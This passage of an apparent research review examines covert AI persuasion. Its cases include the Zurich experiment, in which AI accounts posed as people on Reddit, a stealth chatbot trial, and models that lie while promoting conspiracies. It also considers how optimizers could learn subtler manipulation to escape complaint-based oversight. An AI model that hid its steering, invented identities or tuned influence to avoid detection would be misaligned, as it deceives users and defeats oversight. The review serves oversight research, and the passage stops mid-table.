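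When ads are labeled, users can hide or report the ones that annoy them. In March, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) cited low dismissal rates and "no impact on consumer trust metrics" as reasons to expand. These measures are informative only if people can recognize the ads. If a company mixed sponsored recommendations into its chatbot's answers without labeling them, few people would dismiss what they took for ordinary advice, so dismissal rates could stay low and trust metrics unchanged however strongly the chatbot steered users.

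OpenAI has a large financial incentive to make its ads more effective. Its annualized ad revenue had reached $1 billion by August, and Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reports goals of $2.5 billion in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. The company plans to explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with ChatGPT's users.

OpenAI is already testing one such format. In September, its *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced Sponsored Agents, which let people who click an ad chat with an agent that the advertiser sponsors. MarTech's *OpenAI ad experiment could change what happens after the click* describes an agent that answers questions, recommends products and collects potential customers' details.

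A business's own agent, reached by clicking an ad, is the closest commercial counterpart to the ebook experiment's labeled hard sell, in which 55.5% of people still chose a sponsored book. The comparison is imperfect because people who click an ad know whose agent they are talking to and may expect a sales pitch. The agent may also have no competing products to talk down. But a business that tuned its agent on sales would add the optimization that the ebook experiment lacked, and its records of returning customers could show whether people who recognize the sales talk leave.

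## Covert political persuasion on Reddit and in an eight-week chatbot trial

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, chatbots that hid their persuasion lost about half their influence over which ebook people chose. Two field experiments tested covert persuasion on social and political questions, where people often already have opinions. In one, AI accounts posed as people on a debate forum, and in the other, a chatbot worked arguments into ordinary conversations for eight weeks.

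### AI accounts that posed as people

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their mind, they award its author a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there from 34 accounts without disclosing the use of AI. Moderators later released the comments with Reddit's permission, and *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyzes all 1,532 of them.

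For each post, language models wrote 16 possible replies. A judge model ranked them in a tournament, and the winner appeared on the forum after a random delay. In one version, the models tailored their replies to the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which other models had guessed from the person's old posts. In another, the researchers used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. The tournament and the training both optimized the replies, presumably for persuasiveness.

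Apparently no user exposed the accounts in those four months. The researchers contacted the moderators on March 17, 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the forum on April 26. Some users may have suspected an account earlier and ignored it.

Users and moderators objected to the hidden automation, the invented identities and the profiling of people who had not agreed to take part. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The company banned the accounts, the researchers withdrew their draft paper, and the lead researcher received a formal warning.

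People on this forum expect others to try to change their minds, and everyone could see that the accounts were arguing, even though the accounts hid who was behind them.

### What the comments contained

Jaidka and Ahmed had a language model label the tactics in each comment.

| Feature | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagreed with or corrected the poster | 93% |
| Cited an outside source, such as a law or a study | 75% |
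| Conceded a point or partly agreed | 73% |
| Appealed to personal experience | 65% |
| Mentioned the other person's identity, such as their age or politics | 46% |
| Treated vivid examples as evidence of how common something is | 44% |
| Claimed an identity, such as a profession or being a survivor | 43% |
| Cited formal credentials | 4% |

No person had written the comments, so the personal experiences and identities in them were false. One commenter claimed to "work in tech" and to have met construction workers who explain social issues better than political analysts do. According to Linch's *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), others posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Readers had no way to check these life stories, whereas they could look up a cited law.

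The AI comments also had a recognizable style that differed from that of human comments. Earlier studies of the forum found that most human comments make no claim to authority, and that people agree and disagree about equally often. A reader who compared dozens of the AI comments might have noticed the difference, but most users probably saw only one or two. The size of the difference is uncertain because the human figures come from other discussions on the forum.

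### How many minds they changed

Linch reports that the accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of the forum's users for changing people's minds, but that figure comes from the withdrawn study and deserves little weight. Public reports give totals of 6 to 12 deltas per account. An account with a total in that range and the average of about 46 comments would have earned one delta for every four to eight comments. But a delta records what someone conceded at the time, and the change of mind may not last. Forum members also pointed out that some of the posters might have been bots too.

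The experiment also had no openly artificial accounts for comparison, so it can't show whether the disguise helped. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some people believed they were talking with an AI and others with a person. Those who thought they were talking with an AI saw little point in trying to change its mind. They argued back less and were persuaded more.

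If this also holds for politics, the Reddit accounts' arguments would have been no less persuasive if users had recognized the accounts as AI. But an account that admitted to being an AI could not have claimed to be a trauma counselor, so the disguise may have helped mainly by letting the accounts tell false stories.

### Eight weeks of stealth argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

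- One group used a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without revealing that this was its purpose.
- Another used an unmodified chatbot.
- The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

The stealth chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations over eight weeks, compared with 0.36 standard deviations for the single open conversation. On a question with two possible answers, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

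Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This conclusion is about how much persuasion people will encounter, and it doesn't show that subtle arguments are weak.

That step is doubtful because the two kinds of persuasion also differed in amount. The open chatbot spent a whole conversation trying to persuade each person assigned to it, while the stealth chatbot could try only when the policy came up. If people who never discussed the policy were unaffected, the effect on those who did must have been larger than the average. The table shows how much larger under different assumptions.

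| Share of the stealth group who discussed the policy | Average shift among them (standard deviations) | Compared with the open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.034 | 9% |
| 50% | 0.068 | 19% |
| 25% | 0.136 | 38% |
| 10% | 0.340 | 94% |

If only one person in ten discussed the policy, the stealth arguments worked about as well as the open conversation on the people who encountered them, but if everyone discussed it, the arguments were very weak. With about 1,000 people in each group, the true average effect could plausibly be zero or about twice the estimate.

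Timing probably favored the open conversation too, because it came at the end and its effect had little time to fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with a persuasive chatbot remained after a month. At that rate, the open conversation's effect would fall to about 0.14 standard deviations, still four times the stealth effect.

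A small effect could also mean that users noticed the attempt to persuade them. A chatbot that criticizes the same policy each time it comes up may start to seem biased, and users may discount what it says. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to measure who noticed and add a group whose chatbot argued openly, but only when the topic came up.

### Hidden influence in other settings

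Other studies of whether chatbots influence people without an announced aim have had mixed results. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models persuaded people when told to argue for a side, but had no detectable effect when they only provided information. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which ordinary chatbot summaries of historical events shifted people's opinions, though nobody had designed the summaries to persuade.

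Hidden influence was much stronger in an experiment that Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin report in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*. Fifty specialists in causal inference, which uses data to work out what causes what, analyzed a data set with an AI coding agent. On four decisions about the analysis, a coin flip determined which of two reasonable options the agent favored. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, versus 50% expected by chance. Only 15% ever mentioned the agent when they later justified their choices.

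The agent argued honestly for its option and the specialists could read its reasons, but they didn't know that its preference was random. They had to make these decisions to finish the task, and the agent was present for each one. People in the eight-week trial, by contrast, already had a view on the policy and may seldom have discussed it. Hidden steering is probably most effective when people are undecided and have asked an AI to help them choose.

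### Why open persuasion works

The strongest persuasion researchers have measured relies on large amounts of information, which is difficult to hide. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United Kingdom to rate a policy, discuss it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and rate it again. The AI moved participants' views more than ordinary people, elite debaters or professional canvassers did.

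The debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half to reply, while the AI averaged 294 words and replied almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI's persuasive effect fell by 4.2 percentage points, a drop of roughly 30%.

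The limit was meant to explain the AI's advantage, but participants also rated the slower AI as more humanlike, so the result gives an idea of how much of that advantage an AI loses by passing for a human in a live chat. The Reddit accounts could avoid most of this loss, since their typical comment was 226 words long and forum users don't expect instant replies.

Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. This is a correlation, and extra claims probably matter less once there are many. A more concise version of Costello and colleagues' conspiracy-debunking AI made about a third fewer claims, with no detectable loss of influence.

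People seem to like receiving a lot of information. They enjoyed the unrestricted AI more than the limited one, felt better understood by it, and thought they had learned more. Optimizing a model for either changed opinions or favorable ratings would therefore do little to make this kind of persuasion less visible.

By contrast, personalization, a subtler tactic that many people fear, has had little effect in large experiments. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that in a study of more than 42,000 people, models that gave more facts were more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to people's attitudes and demographics "did not do very much".

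### Falsehoods inside open persuasion

A persuader can argue openly and still deceive people about the facts. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated with whether people thought their partner had lied (0.05). False claims were also associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models argue either for or against conspiracy theories that people were unsure about. The models could lie. People could see which side the AI was on, yet they rated the AI promoting the theory as more informative than the AI debunking it, and came away with greater trust in AI.

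Optimization can produce hidden manipulation even when the persuasion is obvious. Users may recognize an argument as persuasion without noticing that the statistic that makes it convincing is invented. Their resistance could even lead the optimizer to remove the pushiest language while leaving the false claims in place.

General suspicion provides some protection. In DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the model was biased against their party reduced the model's persuasive effect by 28%, and people pushed back more. In the British campaign experiment, telling participants the chatbot's purpose halved its influence. But half the effect of the open conversation in the eight-week trial would still be about five times the effect of the stealth chatbot.

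### Whether people would listen outside a study

Almost everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part in a conversation. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) separate persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Most studies ensure that participants receive the message and measure only whether they accept it.

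Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI persuasion fails at the first step. One campaign in the 2026 American midterms reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted responded to its texting chatbot. Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for about 90% of AI-generated campaign ads, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. The response rate is the better evidence, because an ad isn't a conversation and many other things could have caused the polling error.

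Foreign influence operations have done badly too. None of the five in OpenAI's first report on them scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. But the report covers only operations that OpenAI caught, and it might have missed an effective one. The Zurich accounts would be missing from any such list if the researchers had not disclosed their experiment.

The low response rate changes the comparison between open and stealth persuasion. If 1.7% of people had the open conversation and it persuaded them as much as it persuaded people in the trial, it would change the answers of about 0.4 people per 100 contacted, compared with about one answer per 100 users for the stealth chatbot. Open persuasion would change more answers only if more than about 5% of people took part. This assumes that volunteers would be as easy to persuade as people assigned to the conversation,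 but they might be more open-minded or more argumentative.

By this estimate, a company with millions of regular users could achieve more by influencing them covertly, even if each user barely changes. This would favor subtler influence, mostly because people ignore political messages and less because they resist manipulation. A campaign without its own chatbot doesn't have this option.

### Small effects on many people

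An average shift of one percentage point could still matter if it reached enough people. Across 100 million users, it would change a million answers. Campaigns already pay for advertising with similarly small effects. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* cites an estimate that campaign ads change vote choice by 0.7 points, though that estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

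However, the chatbot in the trial argued against whatever each participant believed. A persuader who wanted a particular result would need to convert only the users who opposed it, so if users were evenly divided, the overall shift would be closer to half a point. Rival chatbots might cancel some of it out. A shift of that size could decide a very close vote, but most votes aren't that close.

It is also unclear whether the effect would keep growing. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after a single conversation and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A chatbot that people use every day could renew the effect before it fades, but each conversation also gives them another chance to notice the persuasion.

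### What hiding costs the persuader

A political persuader may want people to act as well as change their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by some of the same researchers, found that a chatbot's effects on attitudes and on actions were uncorrelated. Conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to act. A model optimized for votes or donations might therefore use other tactics, and nobody knows whether those would be easier or harder to notice.

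For opinions, the score formula gives a rough estimate of how large the penalty for being noticed must be before stealth scores better. Suppose that everyone recognizes the open conversation as persuasion, nobody notices the stealth chatbot, and people can't avoid either. The open conversation wins 0.21 supporters per person and the stealth chatbot 0.01, so the break-even penalty is 0.2 supporters per person who notices. Stealth scores better only if the persuader loses more than one supporter elsewhere for every five people who notice the open persuasion, for example because those people warn their friends.

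A company whose assistant argued with users about politics could lose much more, since users who felt betrayed might cancel their subscriptions. But that risk might make the company avoid political persuasion altogether.

The formula also treats each detection as a separate loss, while on Reddit a single disclosure led to a ban on every account. If each of the 1,515 discussions the accounts joined had a one-in-1,000 chance of producing a user who could prove what was happening, the chance of exposure would have been 78%. With ten times as many discussions, exposure would have been almost certain. Someone planning a large covert campaign would therefore have good reason to make it subtler than the single-conversation score implies. An optimizer that scored each conversation separately would get no signal of this risk until the accounts were banned.

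## What user complaints catch and what they miss

Apparently no user exposed the AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, and the moderators found out only because the researchers told them. Yet much oversight starts with users. Companies watch ratings and support tickets, and consumer agencies collect reports from the public. If users' resistance pushes influence toward subtler forms, this kind of oversight will miss more of that influence over time.

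### From influence to complaint

Before a complaint leads to action, a user has to notice that a chatbot is steering them, mind it, work out who is responsible, and take the trouble to tell someone who can do something about it. Whoever receives the complaint then has to recognize that it describes the same practice as other complaints. If any step fails, nobody acts, so the records look the same whichever step it was.

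Users have difficulty noticing bad advice when they never learn the right answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer two-option questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI advisor. The researchers told the advisor which answer to argue for. On the first four questions, it was always right, right half the time, or always wrong, depending on the condition. On the fifth, which the student had been unsure about, it always disagreed with the student. Students were shown the correct answer after each conversation in only one of the two experiments.

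| Advisor's record | Persuaded on fifth question, answers revealed | Persuaded on fifth question, answers not revealed | Rated how often it was wrong (1–7), revealed | Rated how often it was wrong (1–7), not revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% | 5.6 | 4.0 |

Students who never saw the answers trusted an advisor that had been wrong four times in a row as much as one that had been right four times. They suspected the inaccurate advisor of more errors, but this didn't affect whether they believed it. A third experiment, which randomly assigned students to see the answers or not, showed the same pattern for questions students had answered correctly with great confidence. People who keep following a chatbot's advice seem unlikely to complain about it.

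Even students who saw the answers couldn't tell why the advisor was wrong. They thought it about equally likely that the always-wrong advisor had made mistakes (5.7 out of 7) and that someone had told it to mislead them (5.9). Such a user might report a bug, and the company might pass the complaint to whoever works on accuracy.

Users also disagree about whom to blame. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, 34 people in their late teens and twenties compared pairs of chatbot replies in which one reply contained a dark pattern. Some blamed the company or its developers for the manipulation, some blamed the model or the user, and some thought the responsibility was shared or unclear. Someone who blames themselves for trusting a chatbot has less reason to complain to the company.

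Thirty-one of the 34 participants recognized unrequested product recommendations as manipulative, but only 19 recognized needless length and follow-up questions, and only 17 excessive flattery. One participant found it "heart-warming" when, in one scenario, the chatbot congratulated a user who had stopped taking medication. The participants saw a cleaner reply alongside the manipulative one, and an interviewer asked them whether anything felt manipulative, so people probably notice less in ordinary use.

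### Whom people tell

There is little data on how often people complain about being steered by a chatbot, but the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has surveyed fraud victims. Anderson (2021), in *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, analyzed its surveys from 2005, 2011 and 2017. Victims complained to someone other than family and friends in about 45% of cases. They complained to the seller or manufacturer in 30% of cases, to a bank, card company or other payment service in about 12%, and to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau (a private organization that collects complaints about businesses) in only 4.8%.

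Complaint rates varied widely by type of fraud. Of people billed for something they had never agreed to buy, 61% complained to someone, as did 58% of those who paid for something that never arrived. Fewer than 20% of people who paid for a fraudulent computer repair complained, and only 6% complained to the seller or manufacturer. An unexpected charge or a missing parcel is obvious, but most people can't judge whether a technician fixed anything. A chatbot's advice seems similarly hard to judge.

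Other figures also suggest that official records miss most fraud. FTC figures from the 2017 survey put the number of victims at about 40 million American adults. If fewer than 3% of them complained to a government body, as in Anderson's data, agencies heard from fewer than 1.2 million. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*, the agency estimates that older people actually lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion that year. The reported $2.4 billion was therefore between 3% and 24% of the total, a range so wide that little can be inferred from reports alone. Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) says that estimates of the share of victims who report their losses are often below 10%.

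The Bureau of Justice Statistics found that about three-quarters of financial fraud victims in 2017 told family or friends. According to Consumer Action's *New report*, victims may not tell an agency because they feel embarrassed, expect no response, don't know where to complain or don't know that anyone defrauded them.

People who complain also differ from people who don't. Anderson found that more educated victims were more likely to complain. In Luguri and Strahilevitz's first website experiment, less educated people were more likely to give in to mild dark patterns. If both findings hold for chatbots, complaints will underrepresent the people subtle manipulation affects most.

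Complaints can still show where harm is more common. Raval compared complaints with lists of actual victims in four enforcement cases. Victims outnumbered complaints by several orders of magnitude, but areas with more victims had higher complaint rates. Anderson explains that the FTC designed its fraud survey partly to check whether the complaints it receives reflect what consumers experience.

### A thousand users of a shopping assistant

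The table combines the results of the ebook experiment with Anderson's complaint rates for a hypothetical shop that uses a chatbot to steer 1,000 users toward sponsored products. It includes only influence and noticing above the levels in the ordinary search version, and is based on the assumption that people who notice the steering complain as often as fraud victims do.

| | Hard sell | Soft sell |
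|---|---|---|
| Extra sponsored choices | 388 | 183 |
| Users who notice | 106 | 30 |
| Complaints to the shop, at the average rate (30%) | 32 | 9 |
| Complaints to the shop, at the computer repair rate (6%) | 6 | 2 |
| Complaints to an agency or Better Business Bureau (4.8%) | 5 | 1 |

Users mostly fail to report manipulation because they don't notice it. Nearly 90% of users don't notice the hard sell, and 97% don't notice the soft sell.

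The complaint figures are probably too high to apply to shoppers, because they come from fraud victims, who lost money. A shopper who ends up with a slightly worse book may not bother to complain.

The shop would also receive false alarms, since 11.7% of participants reported bias even with ordinary search. If 30% of everyone who suspected bias complained, the shop would receive 35 complaints per 1,000 users with ordinary search, 44 with the soft sell and 67 with the hard sell. With only 1,000 users in each group, the difference between 35 and 44 could arise by chance. The same difference in rates would be clear with a million users, but only to someone who knew how many complaints to expect from a shop that didn't steer its customers.

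### What a fall in complaints can mean

Suppose complaints to the shop, excluding false alarms, fall from 32 to 9 per 1,000 users. Each of the last three rows below would explain the drop.

| | Users steered | Users who notice | Share of them who complain | Complaints | Extra sponsored choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: hard sell for everyone | 1,000 | 106 | 30% | 32 | 388 |
| Less manipulation | 283 | 30 | 30% | 9 | 110 |
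| Subtler manipulation | 1,000 | 30 | 30% | 9 | 183 |
| Weary users | 1,000 | 106 | 8.5% | 9 | 388 |

Complaints fall by 72% in all three cases. Influence falls by 72% if the shop steers fewer people, by 53% if it switches to the soft sell, and not at all if users have merely given up complaining. The last case is realistic, since people's objections to sponsored content also seem to have weakened over the years.

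The total can also change for reasons unrelated to manipulation. In *Who's in Charge?*, conversations that might undermine users' control over their beliefs and decisions became more common among rated Claude conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why, but one possibility they suggest is that better models make fewer basic errors, so other problems make up more of the feedback. Similarly, a company that fixed a frequent crash might get half as many complaints even if its chatbot steered people as much as before.

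### People who are misled and satisfied

Complaints are even less useful when people prefer the conversation that harms them. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment on promoting conspiracy theories, 1,092 Americans talked with a version of GPT-4o that had almost no safeguards and was allowed to lie.

| | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Change in belief (0–100 scale) | +13.6 | −12.1 |
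| Clearly false claims | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Strength of its arguments (1–5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| How much new information it gave (1–10) | 6.15 | 5.14 |
| Collaborative rather than adversarial (−2 to 2) | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Rise in trust in AI (1–7 scale) | +0.52 | +0.37 |

People gave more favorable ratings on nearly every measure to the AI that misled them, and considered it no more biased than the other AI. A company that chose between the two by user feedback would keep the one that misled people. Ratings of argument strength, new information and tone were similar in a second experiment with the standard GPT-4o.

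People may have liked being agreed with, rather than being told something false. They had chosen theories they found somewhat plausible, so the AI that argued against a theory was also challenging them. There was no neutral conversation for comparison. But this explanation doesn't make feedback any more useful, because an honest assistant also has to disagree with people sometimes.

The researchers then told the misled participants what had happened, and a second chatbot corrected the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. These people had been willing to change their minds but had lacked the information they needed to see a reason to complain.

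Friends might not have noticed the problem either. In a later experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all made people believe their theory more, but none made them significantly more willing to post in support of it. People who keep a false belief to themselves are less likely to be corrected.

*Who's in Charge?* analyzes more than 500,000 real, rated conversations with Claude. Those with a moderate or severe risk that Claude would distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgments for them or take over personal decisions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

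They also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs still had above-average approval, while those in which users had acted against their own values had approval well below average. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives, and many regretted it. "I should have listened to my own intuition," one said. In a similar number of cases, people had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories, and most still believed them. Some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators.

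The contrast fits the idea that people complain once they recognize a harm, but the method exaggerates that contrast. The researchers often identified actions against a user's values by the user's expressed regret, so low ratings for those conversations are to be expected. This method would miss anyone who regretted a message but never told Claude. Ratings also apply to a whole conversation, so we can't tell from them how the same people would have rated more careful replies.

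Much of this influence was overt. In some of the severe cases, Claude told people that their suspicions of surveillance were "CONFIRMED". An outsider would probably have recognized the problem at once, but the users had asked for confirmation and were pleased to get it. When people don't object, their reactions don't push the model toward subtler influence, and making the influence easier to notice might not help.

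### Complaints as an alarm and as a target

User complaints are much more useful to a company as an alarm that prompts someone to investigate than as a target that training or tuning tries to reduce.

User complaints can alert a company to a problem even if most users never complain. Complaints led OpenAI to withdraw the flattering GPT-4o update after only a few days. With hundreds of millions of users, even a tiny complaint rate produces many reports, and screenshots of absurd praise were easy to recognize as examples of one problem. Raval found that complaints were more common where there were more victims, which also supports using them as a warning. Complaints will miss subtle influence, but a company can still use them to find and investigate blatant failures.

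As a target, complaints enter the optimizer's metric, and the optimizer can reduce them by any means that works. In the ebook example, suppose the shop subtracts a fixed penalty from a chatbot's score for every complaint it receives. With a 30% complaint rate, the best-scoring chatbot depends on the size of that penalty:

| Penalty per complaint, in sponsored choices | Best-scoring chatbot |
|---|---|
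| Below about 9 | Hard sell |
| About 9 to 15 | Soft sell |
| Above about 15 | Neutral |

These thresholds depend on the neutral chatbot causing no more false alarms than ordinary search does. A moderate penalty makes the chatbot persuade more subtly, and a heavy one makes it stop persuading. But if only 6% of people who noticed complained, the range of penalties that favors the soft sell would rise to about 45 to 77 sponsored choices per complaint. Few shops would weigh one complaint that heavily. If nobody noticed the soft sell, which the data can't rule out, no penalty would make the neutral chatbot score higher.

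Participants in *The Siren Song of LLMs* objected to whatever gave the manipulation away, such as unrequested product links or a long answer that was "just wasting my time". Training against those complaints would remove the links and shorten the answer, but it might not remove a bias in which products the chatbot recommends when users ask for a recommendation.

Once a chatbot has learned from training on complaints to avoid whatever users report, a lack of complaints is poor evidence that nothing is wrong. The company would do better to find and fix the cause of the chatbot's behavior before using the complaint to adjust the chatbot's wording.

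The effect of a training target depends on what it includes besides user approval. *Who's in Charge?* also tested a preference model, a model that scores replies during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favor helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The test used 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, with up to 32 replies to each. Choosing the reply the preference model scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers were. This is better than users' raw ratings would suggest, but the preference model still didn't reliably discourage such answers.

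### How authorities could find what users can't see

The European Union's AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulation since February 2025. Article 5 covers AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5 also bans systems that harmfully exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

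The ban covers systems that distort behavior either as their aim or only as their effect, so a company can't escape it by saying it never meant to change anyone's decision. People may still argue over whether "purposefully" covers tactics that emerged in training without anyone choosing them. The ban also requires significant harm, which excludes many of the cases described so far. Steering someone toward a slightly worse ebook would hardly qualify, but encouraging a patient to stop essential medication probably would.

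Article 85 of the EU AI Act lets people complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that checks whether products follow the rules. They need grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act, and a user who can't perceive a manipulative technique will rarely have them.

But any person or organization can complain, not only the person affected. This includes consumer groups and researchers who have tested the product. Employees may know more than either, and Article 87 of the AI Act extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report violations of the Act.

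Under the EU's general market surveillance rules, authorities can also open investigations without waiting for a complaint, demand documents and data, and obtain products under a false identity to examine them. The AI Act adds access to training data and sometimes source code, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk, which an ordinary shopping assistant or companion chatbot usually isn't. Authorities can therefore look for hidden manipulation, but they have to choose which of many products to examine, and complaints will tend to direct them to manipulation that users notice.

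Individual users don't have the evidence needed to prove a violation. No shopper can show that they would have chosen a different book if the chatbot had been neutral. The ebook experiment could show the chatbot's influence only for whole groups, by comparing people who used different versions of the shop. A company that runs A/B tests may have similar comparisons in its records.

American law has a comparable gap. Leszczyńska explains in *Defining the Boundaries of Marketing Influence* that deceptive practices are relatively easy to challenge, while manipulation without deception usually has to count as "unfair". Under the FTC's test, an unfair practice causes significant harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. Hidden influence fits the avoidability condition well because people can't easily avoid what they don't notice. But the harm generally has to be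 financial or physical, so the test would be hard to apply to a chatbot that only changed people's opinions or kept them talking.

Leszczyńska suggested letting public opinion help decide what is unfair, and tested what people think of several tactics a dating app might use. Unlike counting complaints, this method lets people condemn tactics they might have missed as users, because they read a description of each one. The method works only for tactics that somebody has already discovered and described.

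### The Amazon Prime case

In June 2023, the FTC sued Amazon over Prime, its paid membership program. The agency accused Amazon of enrolling people without proper consent and deliberately making it hard to cancel. Amazon employees called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about a long war. The FTC said that cancelling involved four pages, six clicks and 15 options. In September 2025, a few days into the trial, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds, without admitting wrongdoing.

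According to the FTC, the cancellation process stayed in place for years, even though complaints should have worked unusually well here. Anyone trying to cancel could see the obstacles, and people enrolled by mistake would eventually find a charge on their card, the kind of problem that Anderson's fraud victims complained about most.

Complaints could show that customers felt tricked, but the FTC needed internal documents as evidence of what Amazon knew. In one document, someone described winning subscriptions as "a bit of a shady world", and in another, someone called unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer". The FTC also alleged that executives had slowed or rejected changes that would have made cancelling easier because they would cost the company money. This evidence matters legally because the FTC can seek civil penalties from a company that knew it was breaking the rules, and $1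 billion of the settlement was a civil penalty. The case ended before a verdict, so it is hard to say how much the complaints or the documents contributed to the result.

The refunds didn't depend entirely on complaints either. Some people who had enrolled through the disputed pages and rarely used their benefits were due automatic payments. Amazon's records could show that they had probably joined by mistake, even if they had never noticed the fee.

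An investigation of a chatbot might find no such emails, because employees may never have discussed a tactic that the model picked up in training. Amazon's employees discussed the sign-up and cancellation pages because people had to design them. The chatbot's developer might still have test results showing that one version sold more or kept people talking longer, but investigators would have to work out from the conversations whether it did so by manipulating people.

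## Checks that do not depend on users noticing

Influence that users don't notice still changes what they believe or do, so investigators can look for that change directly. They can also search conversations for manipulative wording, ask people later whether they stand by their choices, or go through a company's records.

| Method | What it observes | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized comparison | Differences in what people believe or do | Two versions of the chatbot and enough users |
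| Text classifier | Manipulative wording | Conversations |
| Prediction of belief change | The likely effect of a conversation | Conversations and users' starting beliefs |
| Live warnings | How people react once they know of a tactic | The chat interface and a reliable way to spot tactics |
| Delayed survey | Whether people still endorse a choice | A way to reach users later, including those who quit |
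| Audit of records | What the company rewarded and which versions it kept | Internal documents and test data |

In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about research at the UK government's AI Security Institute, Gausen ranks ways of evaluating influence by complexity and cost, from cheap automated tests of a model's replies to expensive randomized trials with people. Researchers mostly use the automated tests, but these can't measure effects on people, which also depend on the user, the length of the conversation and the setting. Trials are feasible, though. According to the institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), its studies have involved more than 80,000 participants in two years.

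### Comparing what people do

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes nine experiments that Google DeepMind ran on its own model, Gemini 3 Pro. The 10,101 participants lived in the United Kingdom, the United States or India, and considered a public policy, an investment or a nutritional supplement. About a third of them read cards with one-sided arguments. The rest talked with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them toward one option. It had instructions to use manipulative tactics with half of these people, and only the goal and an instruction not to deceive with the other half.

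The main measures didn't depend on anyone noticing manipulation. The researchers recorded whether people's views moved toward the goal and whether they then acted on those views, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

The model influenced people more than the cards did in finance and, to a lesser extent, in public policy. It did worst in health, where, without manipulative instructions, it was less likely than the cards to further convince people who already leaned toward its option. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. A company that tests its chatbot on one subject in one country therefore can't assume that the result holds for other subjects or countries.

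The cards are a poor substitute for an honest chatbot because any difference between the groups includes any effect of conversation itself. The measures also don't separate manipulation from fair persuasion. A randomized comparison can show that a chatbot changed people's choices, but someone still has to judge whether it did so by acceptable means.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) dealt with both problems more directly in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. Their 233 participants faced hypothetical financial or emotional decisions, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants discussed the decisions with a neutral assistant, one with a hidden goal, or one with a hidden goal and a list of psychological tactics.

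| | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
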